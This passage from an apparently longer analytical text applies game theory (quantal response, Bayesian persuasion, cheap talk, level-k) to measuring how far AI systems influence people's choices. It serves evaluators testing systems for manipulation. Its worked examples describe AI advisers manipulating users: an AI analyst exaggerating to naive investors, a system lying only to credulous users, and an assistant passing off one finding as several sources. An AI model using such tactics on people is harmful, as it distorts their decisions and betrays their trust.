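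Quantal response equilibrium predicts the direction of the effect correctly. But if both players share one λ and value money in proportion to its amount, no amount of noise gives the right size, as the last column of the table indicates. With payoffs measured in cents, and given how column players behaved, row players' choices imply a λ of 0.28 in the 320 game and 0.51 in the 44 game. Column players' choices imply a λ of about 0.04 in both games.

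The mistaken assumption here may be that players have correct expectations. Someone who plays once has no chance to learn how often the other side goes left. A row player who thinks left and right are equally likely would expect an average of 180 cents from top and 60 from bottom in the 320 game, and 42 from top and 60 from bottom in the 44 game. That player would choose top in the 320 game and bottom in the 44 game, which is close to what happened. So an incentive can have no influence or a great deal, depending on whether people have had time to learn how the other side responds.

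### Is quantal response equilibrium too flexible?

A model with adjustable noise always fits at least as well as the same model without it. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved the stronger result that quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any pattern of choices in any single game, provided every option has some chance of being chosen. This holds if the random shocks to the options' payoffs must be independent and average zero but need not share one distribution, or if they must share a distribution but may depend on one another. The result also covers individual decisions.

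The courier example shows what this means for influence. Suppose couriers accept 90 per cent of the time with a bonus of 0.8, which leaves them 0.2 short of breaking even. Two kinds of shock to the value of accepting would explain this:

- The shock is +0.3 with probability 0.9 and −2.7 otherwise. Without the bonus, the good shock is too small to cover the cost of 1, so nobody accepts. The influence of the bonus is 0.9.
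- The shock is +1.1 with probability 0.9 and −9.9 otherwise. Without the bonus, 90 per cent still accept. The influence is 0.

Both shocks average zero and fit the observed choices perfectly, so the acceptance rate under one policy is not enough to determine how much influence that policy has.

Goeree and colleagues, in their 2018 primer, reply that the objection is irrelevant in practice, because researchers almost always assume that the shocks are independent and identically distributed across options. That assumption restricts what the model can predict. In their matching pennies example, row earns 10 for one kind of match and 2 for the other, and in Nash equilibrium row chooses top half the time and column chooses right 90 per cent of the time. Under any identically distributed shocks, row must choose top more than half the time and column must choose right between 50 and 90 per cent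 of the time, which leaves a fifth of all possible combinations of the two probabilities. If both players also share one λ in the logit formula, the remaining combinations all lie on a curve.

The reply addresses the theorem but not all of the criticism. Haile and colleagues accept that the usual assumption yields testable predictions, but they point out that many papers fit a new λ for every version of a game. They argue that a serious test needs limits on how the distribution of shocks may change when payoffs change. The strictest limit, which they call invariance, is that the distribution stays the same.

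Using the same β for the baseline policy and the new one assumes invariance. Refitting β after each change of bonus can describe acceptance under bonuses the dispatcher has already tried, but it cannot forecast the influence of a new bonus. Haile and colleagues also mention a weaker condition, that a player's shocks stay the same when only other players' payoffs change. This would be enough to predict how an employee responds if a company changes its auditor's reward for catching someone, but not if it changes the employee's fine.

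A pricing experiment that Goeree and colleagues describe in the primer comes close to the test that influence estimates need. Two sellers each chose a price between 60 and 160. The cheaper seller sold 1 unit. The other had to match the lower price and sold only 0.2 units in one treatment and 0.8 in the other. Undercutting is profitable in both treatments, so Nash equilibrium predicts a price of 60 in both and no influence from softening the penalty for being undercut. Average prices were just under 70 with the harsh penalty (0.2 units) and 121 with the mild one (0.8 units). Quantal response equilibrium predicted 78 and 128, using a λ estimated from an earlier experiment on a different game.

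The noise has such a large effect here because the sellers' errors build on each other. When sellers lose little by being undercut, each often prices high by mistake, which makes high prices more profitable for the other, who then raises prices too. A forecast that added random error to the Nash price would leave out this feedback.

### Money, risk and what noise leaves out

Noise alone does not explain behavior in other games. In the repeated matching pennies experiments, the equilibrium with risk-neutral players, who value money in proportion to its amount, tends to overstate the own-payoff effect. In the 2002 paper, Goeree and colleagues suspected risk aversion, which makes each extra cent worth less than the one before. They designed a game to separate its effect from that of noise. Each player chose between a safe option, paying 160 or 200 cents, and a risky one, paying 10 or 370 cents.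 They proved that with risk-neutral players and identically distributed shocks, the column player must choose the risky option at least half the time, whatever the level of noise.

The 68 students who played did not choose as predicted. Column players chose the risky option 35 per cent of the time overall, and less than half the time in each of the six sessions. The same students also chose between simple lotteries, which gave a separate estimate of their risk aversion. Including that estimate in the equilibrium calculation brought the prediction close to the observed choices. This is better evidence than a good fit alone, because the risk-aversion estimate came from different decisions.

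Estimated risk aversion was nearly the same across three sets of experiments, at 0.42, 0.44 and 0.43 on a scale where 0 is risk-neutral and 0.5 means that utility grows with the square root of money. The noise parameter, however, varied fifteenfold, and Goeree and colleagues suspect that this was because payoff scales, subject pools and procedures differed. An estimate of the curvature of utility therefore looks much more likely to carry over to a new setting than an estimate of β.

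Curvature in the utility function can greatly change the bonus needed to influence a choice. Suppose the courier's utility from a bonus t is t^0.57, which corresponds to a risk aversion of 0.43, and accepting the order still lowers utility by 1 unit. At β = 2, 95 per cent acceptance then takes a bonus of about 4.9, compared with 2.5 under linear utility. Goeree and colleagues warn against extending their estimates to losses or large gains, so this example is a better guide to the direction of the error than to its size.

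Other influences on choice, such as decoys, do not work through payoffs. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) describes how adding an option that is clearly worse than B, but not clearly worse than A, can make people choose B more often. Under the Boltzmann formula, or any other model with fixed random utilities, a new option cannot make an existing one more likely to be chosen. A dispatcher that added a worse version of the inconvenient order could therefore raise acceptance of that order, which these models rule out.

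The alternative model adds a bonus δ to the utility of options that stand out, then applies the usual noisy choice rule. With only two options, making acceptance stand out has exactly the same effect as paying more. At β = 2 and a payment of 0.8, a δ of 0.4 raises acceptance from 40 to 60 per cent at no cost to the dispatcher. Raising the payment to 1.2 would produce the same increase.

The model keeps the noise the same across games but lets δ and the set of options that stand out vary. That could explain why people play close to Nash equilibrium in one of Goeree and Holt's matching pennies games and far from it in the others, but it also raises again the concern that the model is too flexible. Kovach and Tserenjigmid reduce this flexibility by using the payoffs to identify options with a low risk of regret and treating those as the ones that stand out. They report that this rule largely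 agrees with play in Goeree and Holt's games. The rule does not determine δ, so an analyst would still need choice data to estimate how much making an option stand out influences choices.

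## Influence through selective information

An AI system can influence a person by selecting what the person learns, without changing any payoffs or adding any options. Economists study this as Bayesian persuasion. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed that it can work even on a perfectly rational person who knows exactly how the sender selects the information, and why.

In their main example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants correct verdicts. The judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so convicting is the better choice once the judge believes guilt is at least 50 per cent likely. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the findings honestly.

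The judge knows that 70 per cent of defendants are innocent and, with no investigation, acquits everyone. An investigation that always uncovers the truth leads to convictions in 30 per cent of cases. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people then receive a "guilty" report. After a "guilty" report, the judge believes that guilt is exactly 50 per cent likely and convicts, assuming ties favour the prosecutor. The judge therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants.

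An investigation of this kind is a disclosure rule, a policy that fixes which report the judge receives in each possible state of the world. The prosecutor's power over a perfectly rational judge is 0.60 relative to a baseline of no information and 0.30 relative to full disclosure. Kamenica and Gentzkow also use the no-information baseline for what they call the sender's "gain".

No rule can do better, because a rational person's beliefs after each possible report must average out to the belief they started with. If the "guilty" report leaves the judge believing with probability m that the defendant is guilty, at most a fraction 0.3/m of defendants can receive it. At m = 0.5, that is 60 per cent. The argument also assumes that the prosecutor is committed to the rule and cannot distort or hide a result after seeing it. An AI adviser is in a similar position if its disclosure rule is fixed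 and people know it.

### A judge who chooses noisily

Suppose the judge still updates beliefs correctly but is Boltzmann-rational when choosing a verdict. With belief m, convicting is worth m and acquitting is worth 1 − m, so the probability of conviction is

C(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(2m − 1)))

The prosecutor's best rule has the same form as before. One report reveals that the defendant is innocent, and the other leaves the judge with some belief m, which the prosecutor can choose. The conviction rate is

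R(m) = (0.3/m)·C(m) + (1 − 0.3/m)·C(0) = C(0) + 0.3·(C(m) − C(0))/m

Only the last fraction depends on m. It is the slope of a straight line from the point (0, C(0)) to the point (m, C(m)), and it is greatest where the line just touches the curve. At that point the slope of the line equals the slope of the curve:

(C(m) − C(0))/m = 2β·C(m)·(1 − C(m))

At β = 5, C(0) is 0.007 and the condition holds at m = 0.676, where C(m) is 0.853. The "guilty" report then goes to 0.3/0.676, or 44 per cent, of defendants, and the conviction rate is 0.38. Without information the judge convicts with probability C(0.3) = 1/(1 + exp(2)) = 0.12, so the prosecutor's power is 0.26. The same steps give the other rows:

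| Judge | Convictions without information | Best belief after "guilty" | Innocent defendants reported guilty | Convictions under best rule | Power | Influence of the rule built for a maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 15% | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| β = 5 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 21% | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| β = 20 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 31% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Maximiser | 0.00 | 0.50 | 43% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

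Here, the more rational the judge, the more power the prosecutor has. Suppose a judge's probability of convicting equals the probability of guilt. Beliefs average 0.3 under every disclosure rule, so this judge convicts 30 per cent of the time whatever the prosecutor does. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that, in general, the prosecutor can gain only if the judge's action is not linear in the judge's beliefs. At β = 1, C rises from 0.27 to 0.73 in nearly a straight line, so the prosecutor can gain almost nothing. A maximiser's response is a step, which is far from linear and gives the prosecutor the most power.

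The last column shows results for the rule that is best against a maximiser. Under that rule, both verdicts have the same expected payoff for the judge after a "guilty" report, so a judge with any finite β convicts only half the time after that report. At β = 5 the overall conviction rate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.007 = 0.30, and the influence is 0.18. Even as β goes to infinity, the rule's influence approaches only 0.30. The other 0.30 in the bottom row depends entirely on the assumption about ties.

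Measured influence also depends on the baseline here. For every finite β, the prosecutor's rule built for a maximiser produces the same conviction rate as full disclosure, so relative to full disclosure its influence on the probability of conviction is 0. But the judge convicts different people. With β = 5 and 1,000 defendants, the judge convicts about 303 under either rule. Of these, 298 are guilty and 5 are innocent under full disclosure, compared with 150 guilty and 153 innocent under the prosecutor's rule. An evaluator who compared only conviction rates would conclude that the selective reports had no effect. One who measured the probability that an innocent defendant is convicted would see it rise from under 1 per cent to 22 per cent.

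### When the AI does not know how rational the person is

The best rule in each row of the table depends on β, which an AI system may not know. In *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, Feng, Ho and Tang (2023) asked how much a sender loses by not knowing β. They studied a Boltzmann-rational person choosing between two options, such as buying and declining, with any finite number of states. The sender wants the person to buy.

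Their results centre on two kinds of disclosure rule. Both give a single "buy" report for the states in which buying is most attractive and for as many less attractive states as the sender chooses. A censorship rule reveals each remaining state truthfully, while a direct rule gives a single "don't buy" report for all of them. A perfect maximiser declines to buy in those remaining states under either rule, so the best rule of each kind works equally well on it. With only two states, as in the judge example, the two kinds are the same.

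Sometimes the sender's payoff does not depend on the state. For example, a seller advertising a product or a referee writing a letter of recommendation just wants a yes. Feng and colleagues prove that in this case some censorship rule is best at every β, and that the best rule reveals less to a more rational person. In the judge example, the share of innocent defendants reported guilty rises from 15 per cent at β = 1 to 43 per cent for a maximiser.

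Feng and colleagues' main positive result is that the censorship rule built for a perfect maximiser achieves at least half of the best possible payoff at any β. After its "buy" report, buying is at least as good for the person as declining, so even a very noisy person buys at least half the time, and no rule could do better in those states than a certain purchase. In the remaining states the rule reveals the true state, and so does the best rule for any lower β, because that rule reveals more. Feng and colleagues also show that the bound of one half cannot be improved. In the judge example, the ratio approaches one half as β increases, because the maximiser's rule yields a conviction rate of 0.30 while the best rule's rate approaches 0.60.

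The guarantee applies to the sender's total payoff, which includes purchases that would have happened anyway, and does not carry over to influence. Suppose that 60 per cent of defendants are guilty. A maximising judge convicts every defendant without any information, so the rule built for a maximiser reveals nothing and has no influence on any judge. For a judge with β = 5, the best rule would raise the conviction rate from 0.73 to 0.76. The maximiser's rule leaves the rate at 0.73, which is still 96 per cent of the best payoff.

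Direct rules have no such guarantee, even for total payoff. Consider an AI shopping adviser that knows how a product's value to the buyer compares with its price. There is a 2 per cent chance that the product is worth 0.1 more than it costs, a 49 per cent chance that it is worth 0.1 less, and a 49 per cent chance that it is worth 2 less. The best rules for a maximiser give a "buy" report in all the good cases and in an equal number of the slightly overpriced ones. The probability of a purchase is then:

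| Disclosure rule | Maximiser | Noisy buyer, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Direct rule built for a maximiser | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Censorship rule built for a maximiser | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The two rules have the same influence on a maximiser, so an analysis that assumed perfect rationality could not distinguish them. The censorship rule has about ten times as much influence on the noisy buyer. Under it, people learn when the product is only slightly overpriced, and at β = 5 they then buy 38 per cent of the time. The direct rule groups those cases with the terrible ones, and nearly everyone then decides not to buy.

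In this example, the adviser has more power over the noisy buyer (at least 0.19) than over the maximiser (0.04), the reverse of the pattern in the judge example. Most of the adviser's influence over the noisy buyer comes from honest information. Full disclosure would also lead the noisy buyer to purchase about 20 per cent of the time, so the censorship rule has almost no influence relative to full disclosure.

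**The sender's payoff depends on the state.** Feng and colleagues give short-video recommendation and search ad targeting as examples, because the platform's revenue depends on which video or ad it shows. They prove that in this case no disclosure rule guarantees any fixed fraction of the best payoff when β is unknown, even with only two states.

One can picture the case in their proof as a seller with two bad products. Buying X lowers the buyer's utility by 1, and buying Y lowers it by 2. The two are equally likely, the buyer cannot tell them apart, and the seller earns a commission only on Y. A utility maximiser never buys, but a noisy buyer sometimes does, mostly when the product seems likely to be X, so the seller's best rule hides a few Ys among the Xs. Hiding too many raises the buyer's expected loss and makes a purchase less likely. The best share of Ys in the mixture is very sensitive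 to β, and at large β it is about 1/β. A rule tuned to β = 10 earns less than a two-thousandth of the best payoff if β is really 100.

However, the amounts at stake in this example are tiny. Even at β = 10 with the best rule, the probability of selling Y is less than one in a million. The theorem is about the ratio of two payoffs, which grows without limit as both shrink towards zero. An evaluator who cares about how many people change their choice would not worry about this seller. But the result rules out a general guarantee like the one for advertising, so how well the platform can estimate β matters more for a recommender system. Feng and colleagues show that, for two states and a sufficiently large β, a sender who knows β to within a factor of K can find a rule whose loss factor grows only in proportion to K.

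### Worst cases for designers and evaluators

The designer of an AI system meant to give useful health advice worries that people will respond too little, while an evaluator testing a system for manipulation worries that they will respond too much. The two should therefore plan for opposite cases, even if they are equally uncertain about people. If the judge's β is between 5 and 20, the designer should plan for a power of 0.26 and the evaluator for 0.50.

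No single human model is the cautious choice for both evaluators. Assuming a perfect maximiser gives the evaluator of the prosecutor's reports a safe upper limit of 0.60, but it would lead the evaluator of the shopping adviser to expect a power of 0.04 when the true figure could be 0.19 or more. An evaluator also cannot assume that an AI system is harmless just because it doesn't know how rational its users are. When the system's payoff does not depend on the state, the half guarantee means that the system loses at most half of its total payoff through this ignorance.

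One can also drop the Boltzmann formula and assume only that people choose nearly as well as a maximiser would. In *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, Chen and Lin (2023) let the person pick, after each report, any option whose expected utility is within γ of the best. They calculate what the sender's best rule achieves when the person always picks whichever of these options is worst for the sender, and when the person always picks whichever is best for the sender. The first case is the designer's worst case, which *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) calls the "robust utility" of a rule. The second is the evaluator's worst case.

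With a margin of 0.01, the reporting rule designed for a maximising judge can reduce the conviction rate from 60 per cent to 0, because the judge is indifferent after a "guilty" report and may always acquit. The prosecutor can prevent this by reporting slightly fewer innocent defendants as guilty. If the report raises the judge's belief in guilt just above 0.505, convicting is better than acquitting by more than the margin, and the conviction rate is about 0.3/0.505, or 59.4 per cent. In the evaluator's worst case, the judge is willing to convict at a belief of 0.495, and the rate is 60.6 per cent.

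Chen and Lin prove a general version. Let Δ be the smallest gap between the best and second-best option in any state, and let μ be the probability of the least likely state. If the sender's and the person's payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, both worst cases are within γ/(μ·Δ) of the sender's best payoff against a perfect maximiser. For the judge, this limit is 0.01/(0.3 × 1), or about 0.03, which is looser than the one from the exact calculation.

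The proof modifies the disclosure rule so that, with a small probability α, the sender ignores the original rule and recommends whatever is best for the person in the actual state. This gives the person more reason to follow each recommendation, and changes the sender's payoff by at most α. A designer can use this change to make even a careless person follow a recommendation that they would otherwise be only just willing to follow. An evaluator can use it to limit how much the sender could gain from a person's carelessness. If a rule exploits a careless person, mixing in enough truthful recommendations makes a perfect maximiser follow it as well. The sender's payoff from this new rule cannot exceed the payoff from the best rule for a maximiser, so the original rule's payoff can exceed that best payoff by at most α.

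The result requires every option to be the single best one in some state. Chen and Lin give an example in which this fails because the option the sender wants is never strictly better for the person than the alternative. In the standard model, the person breaks ties in the sender's favor, and the sender earns 0.5. If the person breaks ties against the sender, the sender earns 0 under every rule.

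Boltzmann choice is a special case of their model if one also allows a small probability of a larger mistake, but the resulting limits are too wide to be useful for most values of β. For the judge at β = 20, they allow any conviction rate between 0 and 1, while the exact answer is 0.50. They narrow to within 0.1 of the maximiser's value only when β is above about 210. So if we find that people are "nearly rational" in this sense, we still learn little about how far one can influence a moderately noisy person.

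### Small errors on average

Assuming that the margin applies to every report is a strong assumption. In *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, Lin and Chen (2024) consider people whose loss is small on average but who may occasionally make a larger mistake. The designer's and evaluator's worst cases are then asymmetric. If the average loss is at most δ, the sender's payoff can exceed the maximiser's value only by an amount proportional to δ, but it can fall short by an amount proportional to the square root of δ.

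To see why, suppose the judge may lose up to 0.01 per case on average:

- In the evaluator's worst case, the prosecutor reports 31 innocent defendants as guilty instead of 30. The judge convicts all 61 people reported guilty, at an average loss of 0.01. The conviction rate is 61 per cent.
- In the designer's worst case, the judge uses the same allowance to acquit people at random after a "guilty" report. The prosecutor's best protection is to report only about 22 innocent defendants as guilty, which makes those acquittals more costly to the judge. The judge can still acquit 13 per cent of those reported guilty, and the conviction rate is 45.5 per cent.

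The same small allowance therefore raises the evaluator's figure by 1 percentage point and lowers the designer's by 14.5 points. The maximiser's value is more reliable as an approximate ceiling for an evaluator than as a forecast for a designer.

This ceiling does not hold for some people who learn from experience. Chen and Lin's 2023 paper describes a person who must guess whether a situation is good or bad, each equally likely, while the sender wants the guess to be wrong. A maximiser who knows the disclosure rule is wrong at most half the time. A learner who does not know the rule responds to each report by guessing whichever state has followed that report more often in the past, breaking ties at random.

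The sender can exploit this with two reports. It gives the first report alternately in good and bad situations, starting with a good one, and gives the second while waiting for the next suitable situation. Whenever the first report comes in a good situation, the past record is tied, and the learner is wrong half the time. Whenever it comes in a bad situation, "good" is one ahead, and the learner is always wrong. The error rate is therefore 75 per cent after the first report, and it is 50 per cent after the second. Each report occurs about half the time, so the overall error rate is 62.5 per cent. The sender's influence relative to no information is 0.125, whereas it would have none over a maximiser.

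Lin and Chen show that the learner can prevent this by reviewing past guesses as well as past reports. After the first report, the situation was bad on two-thirds of the occasions when the learner guessed "good", so switching those guesses would have helped. A learner has "no swap regret" if their average loss from overlooking such switches shrinks towards zero. Lin and Chen prove that the ceiling holds for any such learner who has no private information, even if the sender knows exactly how the person learns and keeps changing its rule. A sender that has to keep one fixed rule cannot do much better than the maximiser's value, even against the simpler learner. An evaluator should therefore check whether an AI system can vary its reports over time in response to what a user has done.

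Similar limits apply when the AI commits to a course of action instead of a disclosure rule. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) studies a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who sees it, then picks any response within δ of the best. Let Δ now be the margin by which the leader can make any chosen response better for the follower than all the others. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is below Δ, the leader can guarantee itself at most δ/Δ less than it would get from a perfect maximiser. The proof again uses a mixture, this time of the original policy and one that makes the desired response best for the follower by a margin of Δ.

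A leader that keeps the policy built for a maximiser can do much worse than one that uses the best robust policy. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which the gap is at least a quarter of a unit. A policy that guards against every possible response falls short by at least as much, so a designer still needs to estimate how large people's errors are. They also prove that finding the best robust policy, even approximately, is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A designer may therefore be unable to find the best policy even when the size of the errors is known.

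### When the person's preferences are uncertain

All of these calculations assume that the sender knows what the person wants. If the judge's threshold for conviction is a 90 per cent probability of guilt instead of 50 per cent, the prosecutor's power over a maximising judge falls from 0.60 to 0.3/0.9, or 0.33. A smaller change in the threshold can reduce that power more if the prosecutor does not allow for the change. If the threshold is 51 per cent, a rule built for 50 per cent produces no convictions, while a rule built for 51 per cent would produce a conviction rate of 59 per cent.

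Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, study when a very small uncertainty about the person's preferences makes only a small difference to what the best-informed or most careful sender can achieve. They prove that this happens exactly when the sender's payoff does not depend on how the person chooses between options they like equally. The condition is the same whether only the analyst is uncertain or the sender is too. It is also the same whether an uncertain sender maximises its worst-case payoff or minimises its largest possible regret, meaning the gap between what it gets and what it could have got with full knowledge.

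The judge example passes this test, because the prosecutor can always give up a few convictions to move the judge safely past the threshold. Gradwohl and colleagues give an example that fails it. A job candidate, who is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified, controls which referees a recruiter hears from. The recruiter can reject the candidate (worth 0 to the candidate), offer a short-term contract (worth 0.1) or offer a long-term contract (worth 1). If the candidate is qualified, the recruiter is almost indifferent between the two contracts.

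If the recruiter is indifferent and breaks the tie in the candidate's favour, full disclosure leads to a long-term contract half the time, and the candidate's expected payoff is 0.5. If the recruiter prefers the short-term contract by any amount, no information can lead to a long-term contract, and the candidate's payoff is below 0.1. A difference in preferences too small for any experiment to detect can therefore reduce the candidate's power over the choice of a long-term contract from 0.5 to 0.

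Gradwohl and colleagues also show that such failures are exceptional, occurring with probability zero when payoffs are drawn at random. This is reassuring about tiny errors in a typical model, but it does not establish how small an error must be to be harmless. The result is also less reassuring when options are close substitutes by design, such as two subscription plans with nearly the same terms. An analyst who enters the same value for both creates the kind of tie that makes the estimate fragile. A simple check is to recalculate the AI's power with ties broken against it. For the recruiter, the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0, while for the judge, a slightly more cautious disclosure rule restores almost all of the 0.60.

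## Influence on people who reason only a few steps about the AI

The prosecutor in the persuasion example had to commit to a disclosure rule and report the findings honestly. Many AI systems, by contrast, can send any message in any situation, and the person cannot see the rule behind it. Economists call this cheap talk, because the sender faces no greater penalty for a false message than for a true one.

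Suppose the prosecutor knows whether each defendant is guilty and just tells the judge "guilty" or "innocent". As before, 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts only if guilt seems at least 50 per cent likely. The prosecutor says "guilty" every time. The result depends on what the judge thinks the prosecutor is doing:

- A level-0 judge takes the message literally and convicts.
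- A level-1 judge best-responds to a truthful prosecutor, and so also convicts.
- A level-2 judge expects a prosecutor who exploits level-1 judges. Such a prosecutor would call everyone guilty, so the message carries no information and the judge acquits.

Compared with silence, the prosecutor's influence is 1 on the level-0 and level-1 judges and 0 on the level-2 judge. In a mixed population, the average influence equals the share of judges who believe the message. If that share is above 60 per cent, a lying prosecutor gets more convictions than a committed one could get from perfectly rational judges.

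These results depend on how level-0 players are assumed to behave. In the version of level-k described earlier, a level-0 player chooses at random. A judge who expected random messages would ignore them, so the influence at level 1 would be 0 instead of 1. Researchers who study communication therefore usually assume that a level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes what it is told.

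In equilibrium, the influence is 0. If one message led to more convictions than the other, the prosecutor would send it about everyone, and a judge who correctly expected this would learn nothing from it. Noise does not change this, because the prosecutor values a conviction equally whether or not the defendant is guilty, and so says "innocent" by mistake equally often about guilty and innocent defendants. A judge with β = 5 who understands this convicts 12 per cent of the time with or without the message, while a judge with the same β who believes the message convicts 99 per cent of the time, an influence of 0.87. All of that influence comes from the judge's mistaken belief about the prosecutor, and quantal response equilibrium assumes that nobody holds such mistaken beliefs.

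### Senders who know that some people are credulous

*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) starts from the Allies' decision to feint at Calais and land in Normandy on D-Day. Some players in the model are rational and know how common the other types are. The others are boundedly rational and follow simple rules, such as believing every message or assuming that every message is a lie. In some cases, rational senders exploit the boundedly rational receivers but do not fool the rational ones, while in others the rational players' strategies protect everyone.

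A simplified version shows how both can happen. An attacker announces one of two landing sites, lands at either, and wins if the defender is guarding the wrong one. Believers guard the announced site, and all other defenders are rational. An attacker who always lands at the unannounced site beats every believer but no rational defender. An attacker who makes the announcement uninformative wins half the time against everyone. Lying is therefore the better strategy only if more than half of defenders are believers. Believers lose every time when they make up 70 per cent of defenders but only half the time when they make up 30 per cent, although they reason the same way in both cases.

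This protection holds only if the attacker uses one policy for everybody. An AI system that could identify the believers could lie to them alone, so anyone estimating its power should state whether it can tailor its messages.

The judge's yes-or-no choice also limits how much a sender can gain from each believer. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, study a sender who wants to shift an open-ended quantity, such as investors' average estimate of a share's value. The true value is x, and the sender wants the average estimate to be x + b. A share α of investors believe whatever they hear. The rest know how much the sender exaggerates and subtract it. In the equilibrium that Kartik and colleagues derive, the sender announces x + b/α, and the average estimate is

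α·(x + b/α) + (1 − α)·x = x + b

An AI analyst gets exactly the average estimate it wants, however few investors are naive. If a share is worth $100 and the analyst wants an average estimate of $105, it announces $110 when half of investors are naive and $150 when a tenth are. The sophisticated investors still estimate $100. The naive ones overestimate by $10 in the first case and $50 in the second, so each naive investor makes a larger error when there are fewer of them.

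This result requires a sender who cares only about the average and can make any claim, however high. If 1 per cent of investors were naive, those investors would have to accept a value of $600. Real people would probably become suspicious well before that. Kartik and colleagues also study a single receiver who may be naive. Exaggeration then hurts the sender, because a naive receiver would go higher than even the sender wants.

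In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's standard model of cheap talk, everyone is rational, and a conflict of interest between sender and receiver reduces the information conveyed but deceives nobody on average. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) finds that when the receiver may be naive, language is inflated and actions are biased, but the information conveyed is more precise than when everyone is rational. An evaluator who tested only sophisticated users might therefore conclude that an AI adviser was informative and harmless, even though the same messages misled naive users.

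### How far people believe a biased sender

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) tested the standard model on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. A computer drew a number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the sender, who sent a message about it. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the number, and senders earned most if the action exceeded it by a bias d, known to both players. No two people were paired more than once. The table compares correlations in the most informative equilibrium with those in the main sessions.

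| Sender's bias d | Number and message: predicted | Observed | Message and action: predicted | Observed | Number and action: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

As the theory predicts, communication declined as the bias grew. But when the bias d was 1.2 or more, senders revealed more and receivers relied on messages more than they would in equilibrium. At d = 4, receivers in equilibrium would ignore messages and always choose 5. In the experiment, they chose 7 or more half the time after a message of 9, but only 10 per cent of the time after a message of 5. Receivers saw only the message, so sending 9 instead of 5 had an influence of about 0.40 on whether they chose 7 or more.

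The senders' total gain was much smaller. Across all 580 rounds with d = 4, the average action was 5.6 and the average number was 4.9, so senders gained about 0.6 points of the 4 they wanted. The message scale stopped at 9, which prevented the unlimited exaggeration in Kartik and colleagues' model. Receivers still lost points by trusting senders, earning an average of 66 a round when always choosing 5 would have earned about 72.

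Cai and Wang then classified 32 people who had played 31 rounds at d = 4. They count the believer as level 0, so their level-1 receiver is level 2 here. This receiver expects senders to add 4 to the true number, up to the maximum of 9. A message of 7 therefore means 3. A message of 9 could mean 5, 7 or 9, so the best reply to it is 7. Deeper reasoning leads this receiver to discount the message, but not to ignore it as the level-2 judge does.

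As receivers, only 3 of the 32 people consistently believed the messages, and 3 decoded them in this way. Another 11 chose close to 5 whatever they heard, 9 responded roughly as well as possible to what senders actually did, and 6 fitted no type. As senders, 2 people told the truth, 8 added their bias, 10 always sent 9, 4 responded best to what receivers actually did, and 8 fitted no type.

Both level-k and quantal response can explain the excess communication:

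| Session with 31 rounds, d = 4 | Observed | Equilibrium | Level-k types plus random play | Quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of number and message | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Correlation of message and action | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Correlation of number and action | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Senders' average payoff | 37 | 29 | 36 | 24 |

In the level-k account, senders who tell the truth or merely add their bias leave information in their messages, and some receivers take messages too literally. The close fit depends on assuming that people who matched no type told the truth as senders, or believed the message as receivers, half the time and acted randomly otherwise. When Cai and Wang instead assumed a mixture of the two lowest levels, the predicted correlation between number and action rose to 0.36, twice the observed value.

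In the quantal response account, messages are informative because mistakes lose the sender more points in some situations than in others. An action of 1 gives the sender −214 points if the number is 9, but 40 if it is 1. Noisy senders therefore send low messages more often when the number is low, so receivers are right to take the messages into account.

The quantal response account also has to start from truth-telling. When the calculation starts from random messages, it quickly settles on an equilibrium in which messages mean nothing. Cai and Wang avoided this by starting from truthful senders. Both models thus assume that words have their ordinary meaning rather than deriving it.

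Quantal response equilibrium and level-k make different predictions for some AI systems. A shopping assistant that earns the same commission on every sale is like the prosecutor, because its payoff does not depend on whether the product suits the buyer. Its recommendations would have no influence under quantal response equilibrium, but under level-k they would influence everyone who believes them. A good fit to Cai and Wang's data is not enough to decide which prediction to use for the assistant.

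Experience did not reduce receivers' belief in messages in that session. The correlation between message and action was 0.50 in the first five rounds and 0.56 in the last six. Receivers also relied too much on messages in another session, where the senders' signal was sometimes wrong, so deference to a perfectly informed expert seems an unlikely explanation. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* describes a similar pattern over 25 years of such experiments, in which senders tend to exaggerate naively by adding an amount to the true state, so receivers can infer more than equilibrium predicts.

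### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also overestimate how much they have learned even when they judge the sender's motives correctly. One cause is correlation neglect, which means treating related pieces of evidence as if they were independent. An AI assistant could exploit this by presenting one finding as the conclusion of several sources.

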